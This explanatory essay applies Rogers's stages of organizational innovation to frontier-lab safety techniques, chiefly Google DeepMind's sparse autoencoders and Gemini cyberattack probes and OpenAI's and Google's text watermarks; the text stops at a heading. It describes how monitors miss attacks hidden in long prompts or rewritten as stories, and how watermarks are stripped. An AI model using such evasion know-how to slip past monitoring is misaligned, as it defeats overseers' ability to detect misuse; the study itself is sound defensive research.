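# How a Frontier AI Lab Adopts a Safety Technique: Rogers's Stages of Organizational Innovation Applied to Eight Cases

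## The five stages by which an organization adopts an innovation

Diffusion research is the study of how new ideas, practices and objects spread among potential users. Its best-known theorist is the American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (fifth edition, 2003; first published in 1962) observes that people are often slow to adopt even ideas with plain advantages. Rogers defines an innovation as anything new to the people adopting it, even if it is old elsewhere. Much of the book concerns individuals, such as farmers deciding whether to plant hybrid corn. Chapter 10 covers the harder case of adoption by an organization, where the person who wants an innovation may not have the power to approve it and may not be the one who uses it.

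Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are organizations of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ researchers who devise safety techniques, which are methods for making a model less likely to do harm or for detecting when it does. A technique can work well in a paper and never be used in a product. For it to have an effect outside the research team, other staff have to change how they train, test or run models. Rogers's chapter provides terms for describing how far a technique has progressed toward adoption.

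### From problem to routine

Rogers divides the process into five stages: agenda-setting, matching, redefining/restructuring, clarifying and routinizing. The organization decides to adopt the innovation between matching and redefining/restructuring. Rogers calls everything before that decision initiation and everything after it implementation, which he defines as "all the events, actions, and decisions involved in putting the innovation to use" (quoted in Henderson 2018, *Innovation Diffusion in the Legal Industry*).

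In agenda-setting, people in the organization recognize a problem and come to feel a need for something new. Rogers calls the problem a performance gap, the difference between what an organization expects of itself and how it performs. Such a gap can be visible for years before anyone acts on it. *The Process of Adopting Innovations in Organizations* (Van de Ven, 1991), a study of three hospitals, explains that people adapt to gradual change and act only when their dissatisfaction passes a threshold. A shock, meaning an event that confronts them with the problem directly, pushes them past it. In the hospitals the shocks included infant deaths in a neonatal intensive care unit, a new system of payment and the results of a staff survey. Before the shocks, staff had often spent three years or more on activities that prepared the way for the change, many of which were not aimed at any innovation.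 All three hospitals succeeded, so the study cannot show how often a shock fails to produce change.

Organizations also scan their surroundings for ideas, so they can find a solution before they identify the problem. The blog Legal Evolution quotes Rogers as saying that "Answers often precede questions". This is likely to be common in a research company, where a technique may exist before anyone working on a product has asked for it.

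Matching is the stage at which people pair the problem with a particular innovation and judge whether the two fit. They may debate the fit or run a small trial, and they may conclude that it is bad. If they conclude that it is good, a decision follows, and Rogers distinguishes types of decision by who makes them. In an optional decision, each individual chooses separately; a collective decision requires some consensus in the group; and an authority decision is made by a few people with power over the rest. Authority decisions are the easiest to obtain, but Henderson warns that opponents remain and later resist passively.

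In the redefining/restructuring stage, which follows the decision to adopt, staff alter the innovation to suit the organization, and the organization alters its structure to suit the innovation. Rogers calls the first change re-invention, which he defines as the degree to which users change an innovation as they adopt it and put it to use. Rochester Methodist, one of the hospitals Van de Ven studied, ran a controlled experiment on nurses' work schedules, with random assignment. The nurses resented having no say, and only their managers' firm support kept them from rejecting the experiment altogether. The findings then had little effect on what they did, and most units picked the plan that gave them the most freedom to design their own schedule.

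Re-invention is easier when the organization developed the innovation itself. Van de Ven expects "home-grown" innovations to take root faster because the people who develop them can adjust them to local conditions as they go. He offers this as an expectation rather than a measurement, but it is relevant to AI labs, which invent many of the safety techniques they use.

Clarifying begins when the innovation spreads beyond its first users and the rest of the organization has to settle what it is for, when it applies and what it requires of them. Van de Ven retells a British case in which clarifying came too late. A team designing a hospital chose a standard package that put treatment activities in one central place. The doctors on the team made no serious contribution early on. They realized very late that the design, which had not changed, would affect their working conditions and their control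 over their own work, and the hospital needed structural alterations while it was being commissioned.

Routinizing is the last stage. The innovation becomes part of ordinary work and, in Rogers's phrase, "loses its identity" as something new.

An organization can decide to adopt an innovation and still not benefit from it. Klein and Knight (2005), in *Innovation Implementation*, distinguish two causes. The innovation itself may not work. More often, they argue, implementation fails, meaning that the employees meant to use the innovation never do so with skill, consistency and commitment. The two failures look alike from a distance because neither produces the expected benefit.

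### The Santa Monica Freeway diamond lane

Rogers follows his account of the stages with a case he labels an implementation failure. In March 1976, California painted diamonds on the fast lane in each direction of a 12.5-mile stretch of the Santa Monica Freeway in Los Angeles and reserved those lanes at rush hour for buses and cars carrying at least three people. The state wanted to save fuel and clean the air. According to Time's *Diamonds Are Forever*, Donald Burns, the state's secretary of business and transportation, called the plan a "disincentive" and hoped that drivers who sat in slower traffic would leave their cars at home.

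Initiation had gone smoothly enough. The problem was real, a reserved lane was a plausible solution, and an official with authority made the decision. But earlier planners elsewhere had created such lanes without taking anything from existing traffic. Systan's federal evaluation, *The Santa Monica freeway diamond lanes*, describes this project as the first to take busy lanes out of ordinary service. The burden therefore fell on drivers who had no part in the decision and got nothing from it.

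The project lasted 21 weeks before a federal court stopped it, and two evaluations of it disagree. The *Evaluation Report on the Santa Monica Freeway Diamond Lane Project* calls it a success, reporting that 3% more people travelled at peak hours in 7% fewer vehicles, that there were two and a half times as many carpools as before, and that bus ridership tripled. Systan found that the energy savings and air quality gains were insignificant, that accidents rose significantly, and that drivers outside the carpools lost far more time than carpoolers gained. Both can be right, because the lane achieved its immediate purpose of moving more people in fewer cars but did little to save fuel or improve air quality, the concerns that had put it on the agenda.

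Public anger delayed similar projects across Southern California even after the lane ended. In 1987 the state dropped a plan for the Ventura Freeway, and a defender of the plan conceded to the Los Angeles Times, in *State Drops Diamond Lane Plan for Ventura Freeway*, that it "carried some unfortunate baggage" from 1976. A bad implementation can make people less willing to accept the next innovation.

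The parallel with a company is limited because Burns could not give orders to commuters, whereas a lab's managers can give orders to its engineers. But in both cases, some people make the decision and others bear the consequences. Van de Ven, drawing on a study of a failed federal jobs program in Oakland, notes that people stop learning from mistakes when one group causes them and another feels the effects.

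### What helps at the start and hurts later

Rogers ties an organization's openness to innovation to its people, its structure and its outside contacts. The key person is the champion, defined in a passage that Legal Evolution quotes as "a charismatic individual who throws his or her weight behind an innovation" and so overcomes indifference or resistance to it. Champions need not hold high office. Rogers describes them as good at handling people and often in a position that links several parts of the organization. He also repeats a 1963 maxim that a new idea "either finds a champion or it dies", a strong claim that can be tested against the history of champions inside AI labs.

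The next ingredient is slack, meaning resources not yet committed to other work. Slack helps explain why large organizations tend to adopt more innovations. Henderson reports a study of 324 German banks and their uptake of 12 telecommunications innovations, in which innovativeness correlated at 0.75 with a bank's total assets and 0.70 with its headcount. Rogers suspected that size was a proxy for other factors, including slack and technical expertise. But Van de Ven found no evidence that extra time and money help people learn by trial and error when the situation is highly ambiguous. In the projects he followed, the extra resources often just hid the underlying problem for longer.

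Centralization is the degree to which a few people hold the power in an organization, and formalization is the degree to which the organization requires people to follow rules and procedures. Both hinder initiation and help implementation. Legal Evolution explains that in centralized organizations, senior leaders are too far from daily operations to see which problems need solving or which solutions would work, but once they have chosen something, their power lets them push it through. Formal rules plausibly work in a similar way, leaving staff little room to try what the procedure does not foresee but later providing the easiest way to get everyone to do the new thing the same way. Expertise has the opposite effect, because highly trained staff quickly see the worth of an idea but are slow to agree on how to carry it out.

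Since these effects partly cancel out, structure predicts overall success poorly. *Diffusion of Modern Software Practices*, a study of how programming methods spread, gave this as the reason earlier research on centralization and formalization had produced mixed results. It added that much depends on whether an innovation suits the individuals who must use it and whose interests it serves.

An innovation's features appear to affect adoption more than the organization's structure does. Legal Evolution cites a study of 25 hospitals and 12 medical technologies that scored adoption on a nine-point scale, from staff awareness to expanding a technology already in regular use. The technology's features explained 40% of the variation, while leadership and organizational factors explained 11%. The most important features were whether the benefits were easy to observe and whether the technology was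 simple and low in risk. This is one study in one city, but its result is a problem for safety work, whose benefits are often hard to observe because they consist of accidents that don't happen.

Henderson's comparison of two nineteenth-century medical innovations shows why some innovations spread faster than others. The anaesthetic ether spread fast because it made the surgeon's own work easier and anyone in the room could see its effect. Antisepsis spread slowly because it required a lot from doctors, was hard to try on a small scale, and had a benefit visible only in figures that took weeks or months to collect. A safety technique that slows an engineer's training run today to lower some risk next year is more like antisepsis than ether.

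The resulting advice is to manage loosely at first and tightly later. Rogers suggests that organizations that are good at procedure but bad at new ideas set up a "skunkworks", a small, loosely run group kept apart for radical work. For organizations that are good at new ideas but bad at execution, Henderson cites Geoffrey Moore, a writer on technology marketing, who would replace the inventors with people who are good at execution. In both cases the innovation has to pass from one group to another, and it can get lost in the handover.

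### A frontier lab as the adopting organization

Inside a frontier lab, a safety technique passes between teams with different goals. The boundaries between these teams vary by company, and outsiders can see little of who approves what, but labs divide the work in broadly similar ways.

Research teams, including safety researchers, devise techniques and try them on small models or copies of the company's main ones. They have some computing power and some freedom over their time, so they are the loosely controlled part of the organization.

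Pretraining teams train the base model to predict text across an enormous dataset. One run can occupy a large part of the company's computing power for weeks or months, and a mistake is expensive to undo, so these teams have good reason to refuse any change not yet shown to work at scale. Few safety techniques need their agreement, but filtering dangerous material out of the training data does.

Post-training staff turn the base model into an assistant. Much of their work is reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program or another model) scores the model's output and training shifts the model toward output that scores well. Any technique that changes what the model learns to do, such as a new kind of training example or a ban on letting graders see certain text, has to go through this team. The technique competes for training time with improvements in coding or mathematics.

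Product and infrastructure engineers run the finished model for customers and for the lab's own staff. They become responsible for classifiers (separate models that label inputs or outputs, for instance as harmful), watermarks, and monitors that read the transcripts of AI agents. They also take on probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, but they must first build a way to access those activations while the model is serving users. The drawbacks of these tools are easy to measure and include extra computing per request, slower answers, and refusals of harmless questions, but the benefit is harder to measure on the same scale.

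Before a model launches, release reviewers organize tests for dangerous capabilities and report to the executives who decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Reviewers rarely build safety techniques, but they can create demand for them. If a model cannot be approved until a certain safeguard is in place, that requirement helps the lab implement the safeguard, as Rogers's scheme says formal rules do.

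Only some of these teams therefore have to adopt a given technique. A lab can add a classifier on a model's outputs without involving the pretraining or post-training teams, and it can change the reward without affecting the product engineers, except perhaps through the change's effects on the model's behavior. Most of the important decisions are authority decisions, since no researcher can alter a flagship training run alone.

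### Reading the stage from outside

Rogers's stages describe what happens inside an organization, which an interviewer might learn by asking. Outsiders mostly have to infer what happens inside a frontier lab from what it publishes, mainly the system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes the tests and safeguards behind its release. The table lists the kinds of evidence that would place a technique at each stage.

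| Point in the process | Public evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | A paper, post or incident report in which the lab describes the problem as its own | Whether anyone beyond the research team is worried |
| Matching | A paper that tests the technique on the lab's own models; a pilot; an estimate of running costs | Whether a production team wants it |
| Adoption decision | A public commitment, or a system card that reports first use | Who decided, and how binding the decision is |
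| Redefining/restructuring | A cheaper or narrower second version; a new team or pipeline to run it | Whether the changes kept what made it effective |
| Clarifying | An internal rule that sets out when the technique applies and who may grant exceptions; use by a second team or on a second model | Whether staff follow the rule |
| Routinizing | A stated coverage figure near the whole of the relevant traffic or training; the same safeguard in one system card after another | Whether the technique works |

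A paper alone shows that a technique has reached matching at most, however good its results. A pilot belongs to matching if it informs the decision to adopt and to implementation if it is a limited launch after that decision, but labs do not always make clear which they mean. Van de Ven also gives a reason for caution about pilots, citing a comparison of two school districts in which introducing a reform everywhere at once worked better than perfecting it at a demonstration site, partly because top managers lost interest in the site once they had announced it. Two districts are thin evidence, but it is easy to imagine managers losing interest in the same way at a company with a new model to launch every few months.

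Coverage figures are the best evidence for the late stages, provided the lab states the denominator. A monitor that covers every conversation in one product may cover a small share of what the company's models produce. Because labs choose what to disclose, the evidence usually gives a lower bound on the stage a technique has reached.

When a technique falls short, the evidence also has to show whether it stalled, was rejected, or was discontinued. A technique stalls when it stops advancing although it is available and nobody has turned it down. It is rejected when the organization tests or considers it and decides against it. It is discontinued when the organization adopts it and later drops or weakens it.

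Rogers's example of scurvy in the British Navy shows how long adoption can stall. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster gave the sailors on one of his four ships three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day. They stayed healthy, while on the other three ships 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. In 1747 the naval physician James Lind, who knew of Lancaster's result, tested citrus fruit against five other remedies, and the patients who got the fruit recovered within days. The Navy adopted citrus in 1795, 194 years after Lancaster's voyage. Nobody had refuted the evidence, but other remedies had their own champions and Lind was not a prominent figure in naval medicine. The Navy readily accepted new ships and guns during the same period.

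The diamond lane, by contrast, is a forced discontinuance, since a court ended it. Rogers also recognizes discontinuance without failure, in which the adopter replaces an innovation with a better one, as when a lab retires a classifier in favor of a stronger one. Weakening is harder to spot than outright removal, because a safeguard may keep its name while its coverage shrinks or its trigger threshold rises.

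Rejection should leave the clearest trace, because a lab can publish a negative result or state that the technique cost too much. Labs have little incentive to do either, so some apparent stalls are probably unannounced rejections. Papers can also stop because a technique has become routine and its researchers have moved on to other problems. An outsider can tell whether a technique was adopted or abandoned only from a later system card, a policy document or an employee's remark.

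## Sparse autoencoders and probes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, spent much of 2024 on a technique called the sparse autoencoder. In 2025 it tested the technique on a practical safety task and found that a much simpler method, the probe, did better. The team gave further research on autoencoders a lower priority, and probes became part of the defenses around Gemini, Google's main family of models. Both outcomes depended on matching, the second of Rogers's stages.

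### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model reads text, it converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Anyone who runs the model can read these numbers, but nobody knows in advance what they mean. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained in a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that a model with ten thousand numbers in each list represents millions of concepts. A concept usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts.

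A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this compression. It takes the list of activations and rebuilds it from a much larger set of components, called latents, using only a few at a time. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes autoencoders with about 16,000 to a million latents and a target of 10 to 150 active on any one token. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many latents. If the method works, each latent represents something that a person can name by looking at the texts that activate it. One latent in the team's experiments responded to question marks.

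Sparse autoencoders train on unlabeled data, so they might reveal concepts that researchers had not thought to look for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the Google DeepMind team recalls hoping that autoencoders would give a readable version of any activation, which would have made much other interpretability work easier. An earlier progress update listed the team's two main goals as doing more basic science on autoencoders and scaling them to larger models.

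The team judged its progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations with a given number of latents. It later concluded that this measure had taught it little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what an autoencoder of a given accuracy would be useful for. The researchers wrote that "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail", and their work is a clear example of Rogers's observation that answers often precede questions.

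### The test on harmful intent

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the result of their search for a practical use for sparse autoencoders. They wanted a task that outsiders cared about, that they could score objectively, and on which autoencoders might outperform other methods. They chose to detect whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose, including when it contains a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

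The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fit to examples labeled harmful or harmless. The competing detectors used the autoencoder's latents, either the single best one or a small group. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts. But because a probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, they predicted that a detector built on a few meaningful latents would generalize better to new kinds of prompt.

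They ran the test on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller open models, with 4,046 training examples. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some prompts included jailbreaks, and others placed harmful text inside an innocent request, such as an instruction to count the words in that text. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

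The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A detector using one latent could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 latents fit the training data well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts, the opposite of the prediction. The original autoencoders had learned from web-style text, so the researchers trained them further on chat conversations, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the original ones. This lowered the AUROC by 0.048 on the new prompts but by only 0.0018 on familiar ones, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the information that identifies a harmful request.

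Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough to change direction by itself. They also considered parallel work, including negative results on removing knowledge from models and on steering their behavior. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoder-based detectors had no consistent advantage over strong baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but that promising early results disappeared whenever they found a better baseline. The two projects were not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. At other organizations, Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology, while Apollo Research found that linear probes did better at detecting deception.

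The team then announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It speculated that the whole field had invested too much in autoencoders, but it did not call them useless and said it might return to them if someone made progress on their main flaws.

### From baseline to production

The team had included the probe only as a baseline, and its success surprised them. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network contains, but using them to monitor a deployed model was new, so they still count as an innovation in Rogers's sense.

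Probes suited a problem the company already had. A lab that offers a model to the public wants to catch people who use it for cyberattacks, and training the model to refuse does not stop them all. Another language model can read every prompt, or a classifier can screen the text, as at Anthropic. But a monitor as capable as the model could double the cost of serving it, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this is why a monitor has to be cheap. A probe costs very little because it reads activations the model has already computed.

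Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they adapted the method to detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They take the activations from a layer halfway through the model, giving a vector *x* for each token in the prompt. The simplest probe learns a vector of weights *w*, multiplies it with each token's activations and averages the results:

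score = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ, summed over the *n* tokens of the prompt

If the score, after a conversion to a probability, exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model answer.

Averaging works for short prompts but fails for long ones. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a request among many files of innocent code. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens contributes one part in 18,000 to the average. In the tests, the simple probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones.

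Attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that these probes trigger too often on long prompts, but their results show no false alarms on long harmless prompts.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves the dilution problem but causes more false alarms, because a long prompt has many more places where something can look suspicious by chance. A probe that used the peak of a moving average missed under 2% of long attacks but raised false alarms on 14% of long harmless prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

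The team selected a compromise between the two. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest average as its score. A harmful sentence can then determine the score wherever it appears, while a stray token is averaged with nine others. The table gives error rates from Kramár and colleagues. The last column combines all their tests, including several not shown.

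| Detector | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, rewritten to evade detection | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, peak of moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
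| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Sliding-window probe (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better overall than the selected probe. But the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the training chips' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe reached similar accuracy after training only on short examples. The team also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, try about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve independently found designs that take the highest score, and its best design did about as well as the selected probe.

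The last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, to reflect what a product team can tolerate. Attacks are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms would affect many more honest users than attackers. Kramár and colleagues first set the ratio at fifty to one but lowered it because the resulting probes missed too many attacks.

On cost, they estimate that a probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model used as a monitor. They claim in places that their best probes also outperform the language models. Their main results put Flash first, although the error bars are too wide to make much of the order. The most accurate arrangement was a combination in which the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to Flash. Anthropic researchers had found in 2025 that such a pairing kept most of a language model's performance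 at little more than a probe's cost. In the Gemini tests the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, with Flash reading less than a tenth of the prompts. (The exact share is unclear, since Kramár and colleagues put it at 8% in one passage and about 3% in another.)

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defense. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, twice as many as Flash missed. Nanda had similarly said in 2025 that attackers had not yet had much opportunity to try to break probes.

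Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of probes that target cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini, so the technique is past the adoption decision. Their account also shows redefining, because the researchers replaced the simple probe with one that handles long inputs, and a Google group called the Gemini Introspection workstream added probes to the production system. But they do not state which Gemini versions use probes, which probe design is in use, what share of traffic it covers, or what happens when it fires. Without a coverage figure, there is no basis for calling the technique routine.

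### A rejection limited to one job

Unlike the British Navy with citrus, Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, got a result and published its decision, so this case is a rejection rather than a stalled adoption. Whether the rejection was fair depends on what the team rejected them for.

The team had spent a year on autoencoders, so it had reason to want them to beat probes, and it chose a task on which it expected them to. It retrained them when the first results were poor. It also used them to clean its data, finding through the question-mark latent that only the harmless examples contained questions, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. Removing such flaws helped the probe as well, and the researchers acknowledge that this tilted the comparison slightly against the autoencoder.

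A commenter on the post objected that the comparison was unfair. The researchers began with a human concept, collected labeled examples of it, and asked which method could find it. Linear probes are designed for that task. The autoencoder works from an imperfect copy of the same activations, so a detector built on it starts with less information. The model may also represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the labelers defined it, and an autoencoder that captured the model's version would score lower as a result. Smith and colleagues partly agree, saying they had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a probe here.

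These are good reasons not to judge autoencoders in general by this result. They matter less for monitoring, where a lab usually knows what it wants to catch and can collect examples. A linear probe is the right comparison for that job, and the autoencoder did worse. The probe's near-perfect score overstated its performance, as its later failure on long prompts showed, but that failure led to better probes and gave nobody a reason to return to autoencoders.

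The best-developed reply from defenders accepts most of this. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should use autoencoders to discover unknowns, separates acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones, and places the negative results in the first category and the successes in the second. Google DeepMind came to nearly the same view in December 2025, describing autoencoders as powerful for unsupervised discovery but inferior to a purpose-built dataset once researchers know what they want to study. Nanda's favorite example of their value was a contest at Anthropic to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, which a team with access to a sparse autoencoder won easily.

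Sam Marks of Anthropic, who ran that contest, made a different argument in the comments on Smith and colleagues' post. He thinks only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and that more comes from cases where people know what they object to but cannot collect data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that should judge people's professions from their biographies but also relies on gender. Marks and his co-workers used autoencoder latents to find and remove the gender signal without labeled examples that separated it from profession. He conceded that deleting certain words also works well on this task, which made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder ones. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if a lab put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. This disagreement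 is unresolved, and the harmful-intent test cannot help settle it because labeled data existed for that task.

Google DeepMind has not abandoned autoencoders. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection covering every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The company said the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain this effort as a response to a surge of research that uses autoencoders to study how models work. The training recipe includes a penalty on latents that fire too often, an idea the team had explored in the same post that reported the negative results. But the team repeats in the announcement that fundamental research on such tools is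 no longer a priority, and it offers the collection to outside researchers.

Research on autoencoders continues elsewhere. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an experiment in which autoencoders trained on images with one category left out, a fish called the tench, still showed some ability to detect it. The paper suggests that autoencoders could be used to spot anomalies, which would be the kind of discovery their defenders describe. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), from October, uses sparse coding, an older relative of the autoencoder, to look for more consistent concepts. Neither paper gives a lab a reason to prefer autoencoders for monitoring.

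### Who decided

The decision about autoencoders appears to have been the team's own. Smith and colleagues use "we" when they announce it, and there is no sign of an instruction from senior management. In Rogers's terms it looks like a collective decision within a group that controlled its own research time, though Nanda's influence as leader is hard to separate from the group's. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also presents the broader change of direction as his team's.

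In the public record, Nanda comes closest to being a champion. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He had earlier led the work on sparse autoencoders, the method that probes displaced. According to the Gemini paper's statement of contributions, Arthur Conmy proposed the project and Nanda advised on it. Conmy, Nanda, János Kramár and Rohin Shah co-wrote both the autoencoder post and the probe paper. Because the people who rejected autoencoders also worked on probes, the probe did not need an early handover between teams.

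No source describes indifference or resistance that he had to overcome, though. The probe may have needed less of a champion than most safety techniques, because it added almost nothing to the cost of serving Gemini and its error rates could be measured in advance. The paper thanks more than a dozen members of the Introspection workstream for putting probes into production but does not identify who approved the deployment.

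## Text watermarking at OpenAI and Google

Text watermarking marks a model's writing so that software can later recognize it. Like probes, it takes little compute to run, but OpenAI argued over it for years. By 2024 both OpenAI and Google had a working text watermark. Google put its version into Gemini, while OpenAI held its version back and did not announce a watermark for ChatGPT until October 2026, when a European law required one. The two techniques were so similar that the difference in outcome must come mostly from the companies' decisions about whether to adopt them.

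### How a watermark hides in the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark replaces some of that randomness with numbers computed from a secret key. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check for a pattern.

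Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist on leave from the University of Texas at Austin, devised a text watermarking scheme at OpenAI in the fall of 2022. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and three words could come next. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each word. If *p* is the model's probability for that word, the software picks the word with the highest *r*^(1/*p*).

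| Word | Model's probability (*p*) | Number from the key (*r*) | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Here "good" is chosen, although the model gave "hot" a higher probability. The key would produce different numbers after different preceding words, and over many contexts each word is chosen exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply, so "hot" still comes up half the time. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, therefore argues that a watermark need not make the writing worse. Even without a watermark, any answer is a random draw from a vast number of roughly equally good ones.

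The detector needs only the text and the key. It recomputes *r* for each token, getting 0.85 for "good". In text that a person wrote, *r* is unrelated to the choice of words, so it averages one half, but in watermarked text it tends to be higher. The detector turns each *r* into a score, −ln(1 − *r*), which is 1.90 for "good" and averages 1 per token in unmarked text.

A high score on one token could easily be chance, so detection needs a longer passage. If watermarked tokens averaged 1.2 (an invented but reasonable figure) and unmarked tokens averaged 1, a 20-token sentence would total about 24 with the watermark and 20 without it, and chance alone typically moves that total by 4 or 5. A 400-token passage would total about 480 with the watermark and 400 without it, with a typical chance variation of only 20, so unmarked text would almost never score as high as watermarked text. The signal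 is weaker in predictable text, such as arithmetic or a quotation, because the key cannot influence the choice of word when the model is nearly certain what comes next.

Google's SynthID-Text uses a small tournament instead. The software draws two candidate words from the model's probabilities, and the key assigns every word a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, and a coin flip settles ties. If the key assigns "good" a 1 and the other two words a 0, "good" wins whenever at least one draw produces it, which happens 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²) instead of 30%. The key favors other words in other contexts, so each word's average probability again matches the model's. The software runs several such rounds, and the detector checks for an excess of 1s.

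### The tool that OpenAI kept back

Aaronson worked with Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI researcher who implemented and tested the scheme. According to Aaronson, the company's leaders then decided not to deploy it, mostly because they worried that customers would dislike it and leave for a competitor that did not watermark.

The Wall Street Journal made the details public in August 2024. It reported, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, that OpenAI had debated the project for roughly two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. An insider said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reports that internal documents rated the watermark 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is hard to judge without knowing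 how long the passages were or how often the tool flagged human writing.

OpenAI had surveyed the public and its users about the idea in April 2023, according to the newspaper's account quoted in *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024). In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% expected such a tool to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

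Some coverage left out the survey question's condition that OpenAI would add a watermark and a rival would not. Digital Trends, for instance, wrote that 30% of users would drop ChatGPT for another model if OpenAI released the feature. The question also asked about using ChatGPT less, which is a milder reaction than leaving, and people often act differently from what they tell a survey. Still, Willison thought the competitive worry was sound, because a student determined to cheat could switch to an unmarked model. A company that moved first would lose users without stopping much cheating.

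On the day the newspaper's report came out, OpenAI added an explanation to an older post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It described its method as highly accurate and said the watermark survived local changes such as paraphrasing. But someone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting it. OpenAI also worried that the watermark might stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. It noted that even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong accusations when a detector checks a lot of text. A university that tested 10,000 human-written essays with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 100.

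The company's public reasons are real, but most of them do not explain the decision very well. A watermark that a determined cheat can remove may still catch the many people who do not try to remove it. The risk to non-native writers comes from how teachers and employers use a detector, and OpenAI could have limited access to the detector. OpenAI also said it had put images, audio and video first because they carried more risk, which is a reason to delay text watermarking but not to shelve a finished tool. The statement does not mention the risk of losing users, the reason Aaronson puts first.

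Aaronson is the clearest advocate of release on record. The reports describe a split among OpenAI's leaders, which implies that some of them supported him, but name no executive who pushed for release. In Rogers's terms, the watermark had an inventor but no evident sponsor with authority over ChatGPT.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI rejected the watermark or merely stalled. Aaronson says that the leaders decided against it. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it was still considering the method while it researched alternatives, including signed metadata, which attaches a cryptographic label to the text and produces no false alarms. For the period before 2026, "stalled" is the safer description, since the company never announced a refusal and the tool stayed available.

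### Google's test on live users

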